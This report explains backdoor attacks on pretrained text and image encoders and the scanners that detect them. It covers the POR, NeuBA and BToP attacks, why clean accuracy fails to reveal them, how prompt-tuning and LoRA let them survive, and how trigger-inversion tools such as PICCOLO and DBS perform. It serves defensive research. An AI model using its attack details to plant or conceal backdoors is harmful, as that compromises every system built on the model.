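# Scanning fine-tuned and prompt-tuned encoders for backdoors, and why the results differ between architectures

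## Encoders, how they are adapted, and where a backdoor can sit

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a machine learning model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or phrase, a patch in the corner of a photograph, or a pattern too faint to see. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Backdoor scanning means examining a model for such behaviour, usually before deployment. Much of the research concerns encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn a text or an image into a vector (a list of numbers) for later layers to use. BERT and RoBERTa encode text, ResNets and vision transformers encode images, and CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder.

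People download encoders far more often than the models behind chatbots, though encoders get less attention. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), which counts downloads on a public hub for AI models, found that text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from those 50 publishers. Text-generating decoders, the type behind chatbots, made up 9.5%. CLIP was the most downloaded vision model in the same count. One reason people use encoders is speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) reports that for a bounded decision such as flagging spam, a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 2 million public models on its hub, far too many for its staff to vet one by one.

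### What an encoder produces

A BERT-type encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a classification token, CLS, in front of them. It then outputs one vector for every token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two models. The smaller has 12 layers, 110 million weights and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers, 340 million weights and 1,024 numbers per vector.

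Different tasks use different outputs. Classifiers use the CLS vector because it represents the whole text. Tasks that label each word, such as picking out the names of people and companies, use the vectors of the ordinary tokens. When a MASK token replaces a word in the text, BERT predicts the missing word from the vector at that position. An attacker has to corrupt the output that the victim will use. Wei, Meng and colleagues, in *LMSanitator*, a scanner for text encoders, therefore tested backdoors aimed at each of these outputs.

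A developer adds a classifier head to turn the vector into a decision. For BERT, the head is a single matrix W with one row per label and one column per number in the vector. A spam filter with two labels therefore has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights in its head. Multiplying the CLS vector by W gives two scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. The head's only information about the email is those 768 numbers, so an attacker who controls them can determine how the email is classified.

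Image encoders follow the same plan. A ResNet passes small filters over the picture in many successive layers and averages the result into one vector. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. Both produce an image embedding, which a head on top can classify. CLIP can classify without a head by comparing the image embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose description is most similar. In the CLIP models that *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examined, the image embedding has 512 numbers.

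### Fine-tuning, prompt-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, the developer attaches a new head to the encoder and trains every weight in both on labelled examples. This takes little compute for a model of BERT's size. Anyone starting from the pretrained weights could reproduce each of Devlin and colleagues' results in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning. The drawback is storage, because each task needs its own complete copy of the model.

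Prompt-tuning leaves the encoder frozen and trains a small set of added vectors. The idea grew out of written prompts. For example, one can append "This movie is" and a MASK token to a film review, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "good" and "bad" at the masked position. P-tuning replaces the written words with trainable vectors that don't correspond to words. Twenty such vectors for the smaller BERT contain 15,360 numbers, about 0.01% of the model's size.

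Training so few numbers is often not enough. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) found that RoBERTa-large scored 86.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after full fine-tuning, but only 62.3% with trained vectors at the input. Their method adds trained vectors at every attention layer (the layers in which tokens exchange information) and reached 84.8%. It trains between 0.1% and 3% as many weights as full fine-tuning does, and it replaces the word-prediction step with an ordinary head on the CLS vector. The original P-tuning work also updated the model itself, but Wei and colleagues use the name only for the version that keeps the model frozen, and this report does the same from here on.

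Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes what the encoder's layers compute but restricts the form of the change so that few numbers need training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a d-by-k weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 768-by-768 matrix and r = 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and ship a single matrix of the usual shape. Because the result looks like an ordinary set of weights, a recipient needs the original encoder to recover the change, by subtracting W₀.

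| Method | What training adjusts | The encoder's own weights | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Encoder and head | All change | 100% |
| P-tuning | Vectors added to the input | Frozen | About 0.01% |
| P-tuning v2 | Vectors added at every attention layer | Frozen | 0.1% to 3% |
| LoRA | Thin matrices beside chosen weight matrices | Frozen in training, can absorb the change later | About 0.2% for RoBERTa |

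The share matters because training on clean data tends to overwrite old behaviour, including backdoors, and the lighter methods overwrite less. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted a rare-word trigger in BERT and then adapted the model to clean film reviews in several ways. The trigger still worked on 77.6% of the test inputs that contained it after full fine-tuning, and on more than 98% after LoRA, prompt-tuning or either version of P-tuning.

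### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a company builds a spam filter on a downloaded encoder and tests it on 1,000 emails, half of them spam. The filter labels 490 of the spam messages and 495 of the legitimate ones correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs it classifies correctly, is therefore 985 out of 1,000, or 98.5%. The same filter built on an untampered encoder might get 987 right, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

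Without the trigger, 10 of the 500 spam messages reached the inbox. The attacker now adds the trigger, say a meaningless two-letter string, to each message, and 475 get through. The attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended wrong output, is therefore 95%.

These numbers are invented but not exaggerated. Wei and colleagues built spam filters for the Enron dataset by applying P-tuning v2 to RoBERTa-base. Clean accuracy was 98.71% with the original encoder and 98.57% with one of their backdoored encoders. The attack success rate with that backdoored encoder was 98.78%.

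Studies differ in what they count as a success. In the toy example, one could put the trigger into all 1,000 emails and count every message that the filter then labels legitimate. If the 500 legitimate ones all pass, the ASR rises to 97.5%, but a filter that ignores the trigger would still score about 50%, because half the mail is legitimate. Wei and colleagues count any wrong label as a success and try each of the attacker's six triggers on an input, so only one of them has to work. Jindal and colleagues count only images classified as one particular target class. The difference between an ASR of 90% in one paper and 80% in another may therefore be due as much to how successes were counted as to the attack.

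### Three places for a backdoor, and who could put it there

The fault in the spam filter could lie in the encoder's weights, in the small trained part that adapts it, or in the head.

A backdoor can affect the most systems when it sits in the encoder. The leading attacks on text encoders make the encoder output a fixed vector, chosen in advance by the attacker, whenever the trigger is present. Any head the company later trains will assign that vector to some label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the task, and one encoder can compromise every system built on it. For this reason, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends scanning encoders directly instead of relying on checks of the finished classifier.

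The encoder can also be clean while the trained prompt carries the backdoor. In some prompt-tuned CLIP models, a small network called a meta-network computes the prompt vectors from each image, and an attacker can plant the backdoor there. The encoders in such a model match the public originals exactly, so a scanner that analyses only their outputs cannot find the backdoor. Wei and colleagues doubt that attacks on trained prompts matter much in practice, since prompts take few resources to train and few users need to accept a stranger's. Jindal and colleagues observe, however, that many organisations lack the data, computing power or expertise to train prompts and hand this step to a contractor. The doubt is reasonable for a team that trains its own prompts, but it should not reassure a team that has received a finished model from outside.

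A backdoor has less room in the head, because a head on top of a clean encoder can react to a trigger only if the trigger already changes the encoder's output vector. But if an attacker has trained the whole classifier end to end, the encoder and head may together link the trigger to the label. Some scanners depend on the head's part in that link. PICCOLO, which searches language models for trigger words, has a checking step that assumes the backdoor is in the head, and Wei and colleagues had to remove that step before trying PICCOLO on backdoored encoders.

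A recurring attacker in this literature is the model publisher, who controls the encoder but usually not what happens to it afterwards. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a backdoored encoder to a hub and advertises it as suitable for spam detection. Once a spam-filtering service has adopted it, the attacker probes the service to see which trigger gets mail through. Poisoning RoBERTa-base took them less than 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a publisher whose backdoor in a vision encoder stays dormant until the victim adapts the model, which makes a clean scan at download less reassuring. An encoder from an honest publisher can also be backdoored. *DEFUSE* (2026) includes the case of an outsider who slips poisoned images into the unlabelled data from which an encoder learns.

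A training contractor knows more because the customer hands over the task, the data and the labels, so the contractor can pick the exact class that triggered inputs should be assigned to. Jindal and colleagues assume that the contractor follows the agreed prompt-tuning procedure, leaves the encoders frozen and delivers an accurate model, but hides a backdoor in the learned prompt, the only part the job required training.

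### Scanners, input filters and what they work with

A scanner checks a whole model for backdoors, whereas an input filter checks each input while the model is in service. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between model-level detection and input-level defence. Zhao and colleagues use a filter for text. They train a second copy of the suspect model on randomly assigned labels, which leaves it unsure about normal texts but still very confident about triggered ones, and they reject any input on which its confidence is extreme. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a filter for vision encoders. A filter can catch an attack only once an attacker sends a triggered input, and it adds computation to every input. A scan runs once and can keep a backdoored model from entering service. LMSanitator does both, scanning first and then, if the user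 insists on keeping a flagged encoder, monitoring its outputs for signs of a trigger.

Scanners have different requirements, which determine who can use them. LMSanitator and CLIP-Inspector both require the model's weights, because they search using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. Both also need a little clean data: 2,000 ordinary sentences for LMSanitator and about 1,000 unlabelled images for CLIP-Inspector, which can show things outside the model's classes. CLIP-Inspector also needs a list of possible target labels, since it looks for a trigger class by class. LMSanitator needs no labels, so it can examine an encoder before anyone has decided what to use it for. Both work without access to the trigger or a triggered example.

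Reference models are the easiest requirement to overlook. LMSanitator compares the suspect encoder with a frozen copy of itself, which takes no effort to obtain. But to choose its settings, Wei and colleagues trained five shadow models for each architecture and backdoored them with a known attack. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to do that work first or borrow settings from another architecture.

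### False positives, false negatives and AUROC

A scanner gives a false positive when it flags a clean model as backdoored, and a false negative when it passes a backdoored model as clean. When Wei and colleagues scanned the CLS outputs of 60 clean and 60 backdoored RoBERTa-base models, LMSanitator flagged 9 of the clean models and missed none of the backdoored ones, a detection accuracy of 92.5% (111 of 120). A scanner that passed every clean model but missed nine backdoored ones would have the same accuracy, though most users would think it much worse.

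Many scanners give each model a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. Researchers can compare scanners without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three backdoored models score 5, 4 and 1.5 and three clean ones score 2, 1 and 0.5, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On prompt-tuned CLIP models, Jindal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.973 for CLIP-Inspector and, for two older scanners, 0.687 (Pixel Backdoor) and 0.495 (Neural Cleanse).

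A detector with a good AUROC still needs a threshold. In the example of six models, a threshold of 3 misses one backdoor and a threshold of 1.2 raises one false alarm, though the scores and the AUROC are the same. A threshold that works for one architecture may also fail on another. Wei and colleagues found that architectures differ in how sensitive they are to LMSanitator's thresholds and learning rate, so they trained their shadow models.

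## Why accuracy on clean data does not reveal a backdoor

Measuring accuracy on an ordinary test set has almost no chance of revealing a backdoor, because almost none of the examples contain the trigger.

### The trigger hardly ever appears in a test set

Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger. The accuracy that a test can be expected to measure is a weighted average:

measured accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy without the trigger + p × accuracy with the trigger

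Suppose the trigger occurs in one sentence out of 100,000, and a spam filter classifies 98% of trigger-free sentences correctly. Even if the backdoor makes the filter misclassify every sentence with the trigger, expected accuracy only falls from 98% to 97.999%. About 98 out of 100 test sets of 2,000 sentences would contain no trigger at all. Random variation in which sentences are included in the test set changes the measured accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, roughly 300 times as much as the backdoor does.

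Collecting more test data barely helps. A tester would need about 300,000 labelled sentences for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and nothing would distinguish the resulting mistake from the roughly 6,000 ordinary ones.

These figures overstate how well the test works, since an attacker can pick a string that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case p is zero. A common word can also serve as the trigger. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tried "the" as a trigger in BERT. It appeared about 40,000 times in the 8,000 reviews they used for fine-tuning, yet clean accuracy was 94.2%, close to that of their other models. The encoder had learned to react only when a text contained "the" more often than usual.

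A backdoor could still show up in the first term of the average if planting it made the encoder worse on ordinary inputs, so attackers train their models to avoid this. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor as a second task learned alongside the main one, with the requirement that accuracy on the main task stay close to that of a clean model.

### How one vector controls a classifier that doesn't exist yet

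A task-agnostic backdoor is one that an attacker plants in a pretrained encoder without knowing what the encoder will be used for. Three such attacks recur in research on scanners. Shen and colleagues introduced POR, short for "predefined output representation". *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, the neuron-level backdoor attack. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BToP, which targets classifiers that work by filling in a masked word.

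All three have the same two aims. Write f₀ for the original encoder and f for the backdoored one, x for an ordinary text and x* for the same text with the trigger added. The attacker wants

- f(x*) ≈ v, where v is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the text
- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so that ordinary texts get their normal output

Wei and colleagues call v the predefined vector, or PV. POR and NeuBA plant it in the output for the CLS token, and BToP plants it in the output for the MASK token. To achieve the second aim, POR directly keeps the outputs for ordinary texts close to those of a clean copy, whereas NeuBA and BToP keep training the model on its original word-prediction task and rely on that to preserve its abilities.

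The victim's classifier inherits the backdoor because the head's only input is the encoder's output. Consider a hypothetical spam filter whose encoder outputs four numbers instead of 768, and let the planted vector be (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the head learned the weights (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3) for "legitimate" and (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) for "spam". The planted vector then scores 0.5 for "legitimate" and −0.6 for "spam", so the filter lets the message through. The wording of the message has no effect on the calculation. Training the head did not prevent this because the training data were clean and never produced the planted vector.

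The attacker cannot know in advance which label the vector will get. Zhang and colleagues found that the label changed with the random numbers used to start fine-tuning. Attackers therefore plant several vectors, each with its own trigger. In the example, the opposite vector (−1, −1, 1, 1) reverses the sign of both scores and gives "spam". If the head also adds a constant to each score, as many do, the label is likely but not certain to change.

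When a task has more labels, the planted vectors tend to reach a smaller share of them. Shen and colleagues planted eight vectors spread evenly over the space of possible outputs. On average, these reached 95% of the labels in a news task with four classes but only 68% in a task with nine. Sixteen vectors raised the share in the nine-class task to 82%. The number of labels reached also depends on the architecture. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the image network VGGNet with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, all the triggers led to the same class in two of three tasks.

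### Accuracy with clean and backdoored encoders

Wei and colleagues measured how backdoors affect accuracy on clean data in two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa. They used P-tuning for encoders backdoored with BToP, and P-tuning v2 for those backdoored with NeuBA or POR. They tested six classification tasks, giving 72 combinations of encoder, attack and task. For each combination, they compared the average accuracy over three training runs with the average over three runs of the original encoder, tuned the same way.

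In 46 of the 72 combinations, the two accuracies were less than one percentage point apart. POR was the hardest to notice, with 20 of its 24 gaps under a point, compared with 15 for NeuBA and 11 for BToP. In about a dozen cases, the backdoored encoder gave the more accurate classifier. Attack success varied more, exceeding 99% in 39 combinations but falling below 20% in a few.

| Attack | Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
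|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | BERT-base | AG News (4 topics) | 92.00% | 91.57% | 99.97% |
| NeuBA | RoBERTa-large | AG News (4 topics) | 95.00% | 95.00% | 99.91% |
| NeuBA | BERT-large | SMS spam | 99.55% | 99.55% | 100% |
| POR | BERT-large | SMS spam | 99.55% | 99.55% | 21.62% |
| NeuBA | BERT-large | RTE (does one text imply another?) | 75.45% | 71.12% | 11.11% |
| BToP | RoBERTa-large | Yelp-5 (star ratings) | 60.84% | 49.88% | 99.59% |

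The two SMS rows are the clearest evidence against using clean accuracy as a test for backdoors. Both backdoored encoders produced spam filters with exactly the same accuracy as the original, but one backdoor worked on every message and the other on about a fifth. In the RTE row, accuracy fell by more than four points even though the backdoor hardly worked. Some of that loss may be due to chance, because the RTE test set has only 277 examples and sampling alone can easily shift a result by two or three points.

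The pattern also holds for tasks that label every word. Wei and colleagues used two name-recognition datasets to test a variant of POR that corrupts the output for each token. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.23 points of the original and was slightly higher in five of the eight comparisons. When the text contained the trigger, the models tended to give every word the same label, as expected if every position has the same vector. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false detections, fell by 75 to 86 points.

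### Could a user notice the exceptions?

BToP on RoBERTa-large is the worst case for the attacker, because accuracy falls by 11 points on Yelp-5 and five on BoolQ. The Yelp-5 test set has 2,000 reviews, so chance variation is about one point and cannot explain the loss there. Wei and colleagues suggest that P-tuning loses more accuracy than P-tuning v2 because it trains fewer added parameters and so relies more on the encoder. They also found that NeuBA reduced accuracy on Yelp-5 and RTE, and they suspect that some ordinary sentences trigger its backdoor.

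But the user sees only one of the two accuracy figures. On a task with five possible ratings, 49.88% is far above the 20% that guessing would give and almost identical to the 49.75% that Wei and colleagues got from a clean BERT-large with the same method. Legitimate choices can also affect accuracy as much as the backdoor does. On BoolQ, the original RoBERTa-large scored 69.53% with P-tuning and 83.70% with P-tuning v2, a difference of 14 points. A developer with a disappointing result would probably blame the settings first.

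Someone who has the original RoBERTa-large could repeat the training on it and find the gap. This check would be worthwhile, and prompt-tuning means it needs fairly little compute, but a person with a trusted copy of the same encoder could use that copy instead. The comparison would be most useful for a download that has no clean equivalent, such as an encoder specialised in medical text. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this kind of model to attract users. But if it scores differently from a general encoder, its specialised training could explain the difference without a backdoor.

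### Why full fine-tuning can wear a backdoor away

Full fine-tuning updates every weight to reduce errors on the new task. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them directly weakens the link between the trigger and its vector. However, the link depends on weights that the encoder also uses for ordinary text, and it breaks if those weights change enough. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

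Prompt-tuning leaves the weights as the attacker set them. The trained vectors influence the calculations in each layer, so the output for a triggered text shifts a little, but it usually stays close to the planted vector. Wei and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with prompt-tuning on a RoBERTa-base model with a POR backdoor, using AG News training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the attack success rate fell gradually after full fine-tuning but stayed high after prompt-tuning. With 6,000 training examples, the prompt-tuned model's outputs for triggered texts were still close to the planted vector, while the fine-tuned model's had moved far away.

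It is less clear how much fine-tuning data it takes to erase a backdoor. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews and counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the predicted label. For most triggers, this count hardly changed with small training sets and began to rise at 128,000 reviews. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. Wei and colleagues cite the same work as showing that the attack becomes markedly less effective above 32,000 examples, a lower threshold than Shen and colleagues' own description supports. By either figure, many projects have too little data, since most of the classification datasets Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

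Over 25 passes through one training set, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% after the first pass, and Shen and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and trigger strength. A developer therefore cannot use accuracy during fine-tuning to tell whether a backdoor is weakening.

How much of a backdoor a model forgets also depends on what the new task makes it relearn. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on product reviews, the trigger "bad" weakened so much that changing a label took almost 15 insertions, compared with two to four for neutral words such as "can". They concluded that a word's frequency in the training data makes little difference, but Zhang and colleagues found that triggers that occurred in their fine-tuning data did much worse than rarer ones, with success rates below 20% on the Enron spam task. The studies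 used different attacks and measures of success, so they don't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, weakened the backdoor in BERT but could reduce clean accuracy.

Full fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, NeuBA still succeeded on 92% to 100% of triggered texts after full fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, and clean performance stayed within half a point of untampered models. On VGGNet and a vision transformer, it succeeded every time in three image tasks with no loss of accuracy. These figures count the best trigger for each label. When Shen and colleagues tested the BERT model that Zhang and colleagues had published, the six triggers averaged only 31% success, though one reached 98.7%. If the attacker can probe the system, the higher figures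 better reflect the danger, because the attacker needs only one working trigger.

A backdoor is even more likely to survive fine-tuning when the training set is small. Xu and colleagues updated all the weights of a backdoored RoBERTa-large using only 16 to 64 examples per class. The BToP attack then succeeded on at least 98% of inputs in each of six tasks.

### What lighter methods leave in place

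Later work extended the prompt-tuning result to other methods that train few weights. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) planted POR in RoBERTa-base and adapted the model with LoRA, with adapters (small trained layers between the existing ones) and with prefix-tuning, a relative of P-tuning v2. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 100% of inputs for every method and all three tasks they tried, while accuracy on clean data was between 90% and 93%. Like Wei and colleagues, they found that the outputs for triggered texts stayed near the planted vector unless they fine-tuned the whole model.

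Zhao and colleagues studied backdoors aimed at a known task and found a larger gap between full fine-tuning and lighter methods in LLaMA, a text-generating model, than in BERT. In LLaMA, a trigger sentence worked on 14% of inputs after full fine-tuning and on 100% after LoRA, prompt-tuning or either version of P-tuning. Their results also suggest that, among the lighter methods, the number of parameters trained matters. On RoBERTa, the average success rate over three attacks was 90% after the original P-tuning and 59% after P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters. Wei and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction, with success rates above 99% in 20 of 24 combinations for P-tuning and 19 of 48 for P-tuning v2, but their comparison is weaker evidence because they used different attacks for the two methods.

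*Patronus* (2025) describes UOR, an attack that learns which output to tie to each trigger, and reports that it works across more tasks and is harder to notice than attacks that use vectors chosen by hand. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks frozen image models whose users train a visual prompt, such as a border of pixels around each picture. The backdoor stays dormant until the user has trained a prompt, and the attacker must have data similar to the user's. On a ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images. The backdoored models remained accurate on both their original task and the new one, so accuracy tests before and after adaptation would have missed the backdoor.

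### What clean accuracy does show

Clean accuracy is still worth measuring because it estimates how often a classifier will be right on ordinary inputs that resemble the test set, which is what most users need to know first. It also bounds the errors that a backdoor can cause by accident. If a filter classifies 98.5% of ordinary mail correctly, a backdoor can cause errors on at most 1.5% of it. This bound doesn't apply to mail from an attacker, who can put the trigger in every message.

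A large drop in clean accuracy compared with a trusted version of the same encoder is a reason to investigate, though faulty training is a more common cause than sabotage. Normal accuracy is not evidence of safety, even when the backdoor is in a trained prompt, as it can be in CLIP. Clean accuracy also cannot confirm that a repair has worked. Zhang and colleagues removed most of a NeuBA backdoor from a BERT spam filter by deleting neurons that were inactive on clean text and then fine-tuning again. The backdoor's success rates for the two labels fell from 99.2% and 92.5% to about 2%, while the filter's F1 score on clean mail went from 98.7% to 98.6%.

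## Searching for trigger words in fine-tuned language models

A scanner can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up in test data. Trigger inversion does this by using optimisation to look for a change to the input that makes a model behave as if its trigger were present. It was the main way of scanning language models before LMSanitator, and it works on finished classifiers, which already have a head and labels, such as a spam filter.

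### How trigger inversion works

Suppose a company receives a finished spam filter from a contractor. The company has the filter's weights and 20 ordinary spam messages, but doesn't know what the trigger might be. The scanner first looks for a trigger that makes the filter label spam as "legitimate". It adds a candidate trigger to all 20 messages and measures how far the filter is from labelling them legitimate. It then adjusts the candidate to reduce that distance, repeating until the candidate stops improving. Afterwards it does the same for the label "spam", using legitimate messages.

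The distance is the cross-entropy loss. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the quantity to minimise, which in words is

L(t, y) = average of −log P(y | x ⊕ t) over clean inputs x whose true label is not y

Here y is the suspected target label, t is the candidate trigger, x ⊕ t is the text with the candidate added, and P is the probability the model gives to y. For a single text, the loss is 0.01 if P is 99%, 0.69 if P is 50%, and 4.6 if P is 1%. The scanner evaluates the model by the final loss and the candidate's attack success rate on these texts.

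This verdict relies on two assumptions, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) state in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. (The first author is not the Shen who introduced the POR attack.) The first is that a backdoored model's loss falls much lower for the attacker's label than for any other. The second is that the loss for the attacker's label falls much lower in a backdoored model than in a clean one. The scanner can then take the lowest loss over all labels and flag the model if it is below a threshold. Choosing that threshold requires models already known to be clean or backdoored.

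### Neural Cleanse, the original for images

Researchers first used trigger inversion on image classifiers. The best-known early scanner is Neural Cleanse (2019), which *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) summarises. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a change that makes the model assign images to that class, and it favours changes with a small mask, which alter little of the picture. Making the model classify any photograph as a "truck" normally takes large alterations, but a small patch is enough if "truck" is the attacker's target class.

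Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the changes and flags the model if one is an outlier. In a hypothetical model with ten classes, nine might need changes of 80 to 120 units and the tenth a change of only 9. The test needs several classes, because two values are too few to identify an outlier. Many text classifiers have only two labels, so scanners for text tend to use a fixed threshold on the loss instead.

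### Why text is harder to search

A scanner can search for an image trigger by making a pixel slightly brighter and checking whether the loss falls, but it cannot adjust a word by a small amount in the same way. BERT converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, by looking it up in a table of 30,522 rows, and gradients cannot pass through this lookup to indicate which other row would be better. Trying every combination is also impractical, because BERT's vocabulary allows about 28 trillion sequences of three tokens.

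Optimising the embedding directly, without restricting it to the table, usually produces a vector that lies between the rows and matches no word, so no attacker could type it. Finding such a vector is also little evidence of a backdoor. A language model learns only from the embeddings in its table, and its behaviour on other vectors is largely undefined. When Shen and colleagues optimised without restrictions, the loss became extremely small in a clean sentiment classifier as well as in a backdoored one, so a scanner built this way would raise many false alarms.

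### Three answers from 2021 and 2022

T-Miner (2021) trains a generator to rewrite text so that the suspect classifier changes its label, and treats the words the generator adds as candidate triggers. Azizi and colleagues adapted this method from text style transfer, in which a generator changes one property of a sentence, such as its sentiment, while keeping most of the wording. T-Miner's generator trains on nonsense text, so the defender needs no clean examples. In one backdoored classifier, adding "screenplay" to a scathing film review changed the verdict from negative with 91% confidence to positive with 95%.

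T-Miner keeps the candidates that change the classifier's label for most texts, then checks whether any of them is an outlier in the classifier's internal representation. The second check is necessary because some word combinations have the same effect in clean models. Researchers call these universal adversarial perturbations.

T-Miner classified 98.75% of 1,100 models correctly. The models included transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. But when Shen and colleagues tried it on larger transformers, its accuracy on two sets of sentiment classifiers, roughly half of them backdoored, was 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. Each scan took about 51 minutes.

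PICCOLO (2022) returned to using gradients to search for triggers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also replaces the model's tokeniser with equivalent matrix multiplications, which gradients can pass through. An optimiser can then gradually raise the probability of one word and lower the others. Searching for whole words helps because tokenisers often split rare strings, as BERT's does when it breaks the trigger "cf" into two pieces.

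The search produces a list of likely trigger words, but these may be only part of the real trigger and may change the labels of few texts by themselves. PICCOLO therefore adds a discriminativity test, which checks whether the encoder's output clearly indicates that a listed word is present and whether the head relies on that signal to assign a label. If both are true, PICCOLO flags the model. Its developers at Purdue University tested it on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and measured an AUROC of around 0.9.

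DBS, short for dynamic bound-scaling, came from the same group in 2022. It also searches over mixtures of vocabulary entries, but it works with tokens and forces the mixture to settle on one of them. Each token j has an adjustable score wⱼ, and a softmax function converts the scores into shares:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

The candidate's embedding is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these shares. The temperature λ controls how evenly the shares are spread. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives shares of 51%, 31% and 19%. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token's share is 98%, so the mixture is almost that token's embedding.

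Starting at a low temperature doesn't work, because the loss then has many steep dips in which the search gets stuck on a token that flips few texts. DBS starts high, where the loss changes smoothly, and checks its progress at regular intervals:

1. If the loss is below a set bound, it halves the temperature and continues from the same point.
2. If the loss is above the bound, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.
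3. It accepts a trigger only when each position has settled on a single token and the loss is still below the bound.

The second step relies on a backdoor's true trigger having a very small loss. Any result with a larger loss must be false, so the search should move on. In most optimisation problems, one cannot tell whether a minimum is the best available. Shen and colleagues found that DBS flagged too many clean models without the temperature reduction and missed too many backdoored ones without the backtracking.

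With both in place, DBS classified between 90.5% and 97.5% of models correctly on sentiment, name recognition and question answering tasks. Each scan took three to ten minutes. DBS also caught backdoors whose triggers were not particular words. It correctly classified 95% of 40 models when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, and all 40 when it was a pattern of synonyms. These two figures are probably optimistic. They assume a loss threshold of 0.3, but the paper uses 1 for a third attack, and a user would not know which attack to expect.

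### Results from the TrojAI programme

Most of the models in these tests came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. In each round, research teams received clean and backdoored models to practise on, then submitted scanners for testing on models they had not seen. Yan and colleagues later compared three scanners on 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9, half of them backdoored. The third scanner is a classifier that learned to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights, without searching for a trigger.

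| Scanner | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight-based classifier | 100% | 69% |

PICCOLO wrongly flagged about three clean models and missed about 13 backdoored ones, while DBS wrongly flagged about 12 and missed about 22. DBS had done considerably better in its developers' own tests. This may be partly because the developers chose the threshold separately for each task, whereas Yan and colleagues used the released software unchanged.

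Benchmark averages can also hide near-total failures. When Yan and colleagues planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base using ordinary training settings, PICCOLO found almost none of those in classifiers for SST-2, a set of film reviews. Single-word triggers were generally easier to find than sentences or grammatical structures, and the results also depended on how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor.

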